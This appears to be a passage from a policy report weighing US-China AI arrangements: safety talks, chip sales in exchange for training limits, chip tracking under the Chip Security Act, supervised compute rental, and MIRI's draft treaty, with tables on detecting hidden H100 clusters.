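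Making a model safer may also lead people to use it for more dangerous tasks. The United States shared permissive action links for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union but not with Pakistan, because American officials feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over them. China's armed forces might similarly give more important tasks to a model that had become more reliable but still wasn't reliable enough for them.

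RAND therefore prefers subjects with little technical detail, such as incident reporting, risk management and the "red lines" at which a model becomes a serious concern. The United States could also learn from these exchanges, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting.

Sheehan would share more. He would want even an adversary to adopt a method that made its models 25% safer and 2% more capable. If "2% more capable" meant getting 2% more from the same compute, the method would shorten China's lag by about three days, assuming effective compute grows twelvefold a year. That loss seems small compared with the gain in safety. Withholding a method is also pointless if China already has it, as with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which American companies published years ago.

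Tests for hacking or biological weapons are harder to share, because the questions can be dangerous. A chip feature called Confidential Computing might help by letting one party run a secret test on another party's secret model and release only the result. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic. They expect skilled attackers could break existing versions, so two rival governments would need better ones.

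### Chips in exchange for limits

In a more ambitious bargain, both countries would limit their training runs and accept checks on those limits, and Washington would relax some of its export controls. Baker and colleagues argue that if someone could verify how buyers use exported chips, American companies might sell more of them without giving up the security aims of a countrywide ban. Sheehan and the Brookings writers both reject bargaining over chips, at least in the safety talks.

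Washington couldn't take the chips back if Beijing cheated, but it could limit China's gain by allowing sales in small batches. Suppose it allowed 100,000 H200s every three months and Beijing broke the agreement after three batches. China would have gained 300,000 H100-equivalents, about 6.5% of the 4.6 million it had in autumn 2026. By the formula used earlier, this would shorten Chinese developers' lag behind the American frontier by only 9 to 17 days.

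Such small batches would also give Beijing little reason to comply, especially since it turned away most of the H200s it could have had in 2026. Taking Chinese companies off US restriction lists might be worth more to Beijing, and Washington could put them back if the deal failed.

Congress may soon limit what a president can offer. The AI Overwatch Act, which congressional leaders have agreed to include in the annual defence bill, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

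### What inspectors could learn from chips

The chips needed for frontier training are easier to track than algorithms. Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' job into four parts: confirming that each declared training run is what the developer says it is, confirming that it follows the rules, checking that known data centres do no undeclared work, and checking that nobody has a large hidden data centre. Anyone trying to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks, so the system is only about as reliable as that one.

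Inspectors can count chips by comparing manufacturers' sales records and serial numbers with what each data centre declares. Hidden chips are harder to count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) discusses how hard it would be to find groups of hidden chips of different sizes, and calculates how quickly each group could do a training run of 10²⁴ operations, using 8-bit numbers at half the chips' top speed. The table extends this calculation to 10²⁶ operations, about two and a half times what Meta used for Llama 3.1.

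| H100s in one place | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Probably hard |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Hard |

A limit of 10²⁶ operations would be much easier to verify than one of 10²⁴. A country would need about 10,000 chips in one place to break the higher limit within a few months, and intelligence agencies could probably find those. But more efficient training methods would weaken the limit over time. If efficiency triples every year, two years from now a hidden group of 1,000 chips could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with a little over four months of training.

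Inspectors also need to know what the declared chips are doing. Baker and colleagues describe security features inside a chip that could record which programs it ran. Inspectors could also attach devices to the cables between chips and compare the traffic with the developer's account. They could measure how much power the chips use, estimate how much computing the chips did, and check whether the declared work accounts for all of it. They could also repeat parts of a declared training run on a separate, trusted computer to see whether they get the same result.

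The technical methods are still immature, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until researchers have made substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary spying are available sooner. They depend on someone being willing to talk or failing to lie convincingly, and a government can threaten its own citizens into silence.

Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that chips secure enough for remote inspection would take another two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would need regular physical access. American companies would have to admit them too, since Beijing would be unlikely to accept a limit if only China had to prove its compliance.

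### The Chip Security Act and the fear of backdoors

The United States may soon require a basic form of chip verification without any agreement. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to detect whether exported AI chips have been diverted to countries such as China. Sellers would also have to report credible signs of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. A House committee passed the bill in March 2026, and Eastland reports that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

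The department could choose between inspections, statements from the companies and location signals. To check a chip's location, a server at a known place can send it a message and time the reply. The chip signs the reply with a secret key so that no other machine can send it instead. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres and can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away.

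Nvidia's industry association called such tracking "potentially infeasible" in March. But Nvidia representatives privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia said it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install Fleet Intelligence, software that can track the chips' location for US government audits.

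The weaker options in the Act may not stop many smugglers. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's version asks for "periodic" audits instead of surprise ones, so a buyer could move chips before the auditors arrived, and that it gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Even a perfect location check shows only where a chip is, so someone in Malaysia could still use a tracked chip to train a model for a Chinese company.

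China has already objected to this kind of tracking. In July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors, hidden features that would let outsiders track a chip or switch it off. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

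The accusation may have been partly meant to discourage Chinese companies from buying the H20, whose import Beijing soon restricted. But a tracking system that reports to the US government gives China good reason to worry. China is also suspicious of American software. MacCarthy reports that Chinese authorities told users in 2026 to remove Anthropic's models, claiming that security flaws allowed American surveillance.

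An agreement could use tracking that both governments control. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing the designs of the chips' security features so that both sides can examine them. An inspector whom both sides accept might also take over from the manufacturer the job of approving a chip's basic software. For chips that lack these features, the two countries could use external devices that both have vetted.

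A remote off switch would be much harder to agree on. It would let Washington disable chips already sold if Beijing cheated, so sales would no longer be irreversible, but Beijing fears Washington having that power. Beijing might accept the switch if both governments had to approve a shutdown, but then Washington could not use it as a punishment without Beijing's consent.

### Renting chips under supervision

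Chips in a data centre abroad don't need an off switch because the operator can end the rental. Silicon Ranch suggests banning all chip sales to China while giving Chinese companies broad access to rented compute, with some restrictions to catch dangerous uses. China could keep developing AI but would not own the chips.

Chinese companies would have to accept monitoring, and Washington would have to let them train fairly large models. An operator knows how many chips it has rented to a customer and for how long, even if it can't see the customer's code. On the table's assumptions, 10,000 H100s could do about 8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, so an operator that had rented out that many for that long could rule out a much larger run on them. A customer could still split its work between operators, so someone would have to add up the rentals.

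The remote-access rule of November 2026 could become the basis for such a system. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes case-by-case reviews under the rule. In these reviews, BIS could approve some licences on condition that the operator keeps records of large training runs, or that the customer has its models tested before release, much as it set conditions for H200 sales.

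BIS already expects suppliers to keep records of how foreign data centres check who owns their customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, suppliers must presume that it is breaking the rules, according to WilmerHale. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers remote access used to train models for Chinese companies, which makes it harder for them to hide behind an intermediary.

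BIS could also license rentals of chips with slow connections between them. Scher and colleagues note that training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. Chinese companies could then serve their customers on rented chips without training large models on them.

Supervisors would miss some smaller training runs. On the table's assumptions, the 757 H100s that a data centre can rent out without a licence could, in about two months, do as much computing as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking. Supervisors also wouldn't see models that Chinese developers train in China on Huawei's chips or smuggled ones.

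Each licence would also reduce any lead the rule might create. Congress may restrict BIS's ability to grant them, because the AI Overwatch Act also contains provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies.

Silicon Ranch concedes that China would probably find the arrangement condescending. But many Chinese companies already rent chips abroad, so they might accept supervision if the alternative were no access. Beijing wouldn't have to sign anything, although it could order the companies to stop.

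### A treaty that uses chip controls against outsiders

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty that would stop both countries from developing more capable general AI, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is less than DeepSeek used for its V3 model in 2024. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Within 120 days, every member would have to register all groups of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and put them in monitored facilities.

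Under this treaty, chip controls would shift from China to countries that refused to join, which could not buy AI chips from members. Members could normally buy them from one another, so China would regain access to American chips but could use them only under inspection. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing, because a country could join, build up its factories and then leave. The two governments would run the treaty's council, each with a veto.

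If a country outside the treaty tried to build superintelligence, members could move from withholding chips to economic sanctions, and eventually to disrupting the project. Withholding chips could work well against most countries, since they can't make their own. It would work much less well if China broke the treaty. The veto would also make it hard for the council to act against either of its two founding members.

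Smuggling makes such a treaty harder to verify. The draft requires inspectors to find existing chips as well as track new ones, because the danger depends on how many are unmonitored. MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise recommends tracking chips because secret data centres are hard to detect. But sales records for a smuggled chip may lead only to a front company in Malaysia. Estimates of China's smuggled chips differ by more than a million H100-equivalents, so inspectors who had found 500,000 wouldn't know whether they were nearly finished.

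The controls helped create China's hidden stock of smuggled chips, because Chinese companies would have bought many of them openly if they could. If tracking under the Chip Security Act stopped most new smuggling, that stock would gradually lose its value, because AI chips usually last only a few years.

China's own chip production is a longer-lasting problem. Inspectors would need access to the factories of SMIC, CXMT and Huawei's other suppliers. The controls on chipmaking machines and memory hold those factories back, which gives a treaty more time. But once the factories could meet most of China's needs, the treaty would depend almost entirely on China's continued consent.

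More efficient AI methods would also make the rules harder to enforce. If efficiency tripled every year, the 16-chip threshold would have to fall to about two chips after two years to stay as strict. The draft therefore restricts research into better AI algorithms and chips as well. Governments would have to monitor what thousands of researchers, perhaps tens of thousands, were working on.

### How much each proposal needs from Beijing

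| Proposal | What Beijing has to accept | What Washington has to accept | What it would limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate safety talks | Sending experts and sharing testing practices | The same | Nothing directly |
| Supervised renting | Foreign monitoring of Chinese companies' work abroad | A smaller lead than a full ban might give | Large Chinese training runs on rented chips |
| Chips in exchange for limits | A cap on training and inspections in China | The same cap and inspections, and looser controls | The largest training runs in both countries |
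| MIRI's draft treaty | A halt to frontier development, with inspections of data centres and chip factories | The same halt and inspections, and the loss of its lead | Frontier training and much AI research worldwide |

Separate talks and supervised renting need the least from Beijing, but neither would make American companies slow down.

The treaty requires the most of China, but Beijing might like the treaty's equal ceiling, access to American chips and veto over the rules. Washington would give up its lead, so it could be harder to persuade. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt.

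Governments could also adopt the proposals in sequence. Scher and colleagues sketch a path in which governments start with joint declarations and research on verification, then add secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, and only later impose limits. The planned incident channel would fit early in this path. Notice of large training runs would be a bigger step, because each government would have to reveal something about its most advanced projects.
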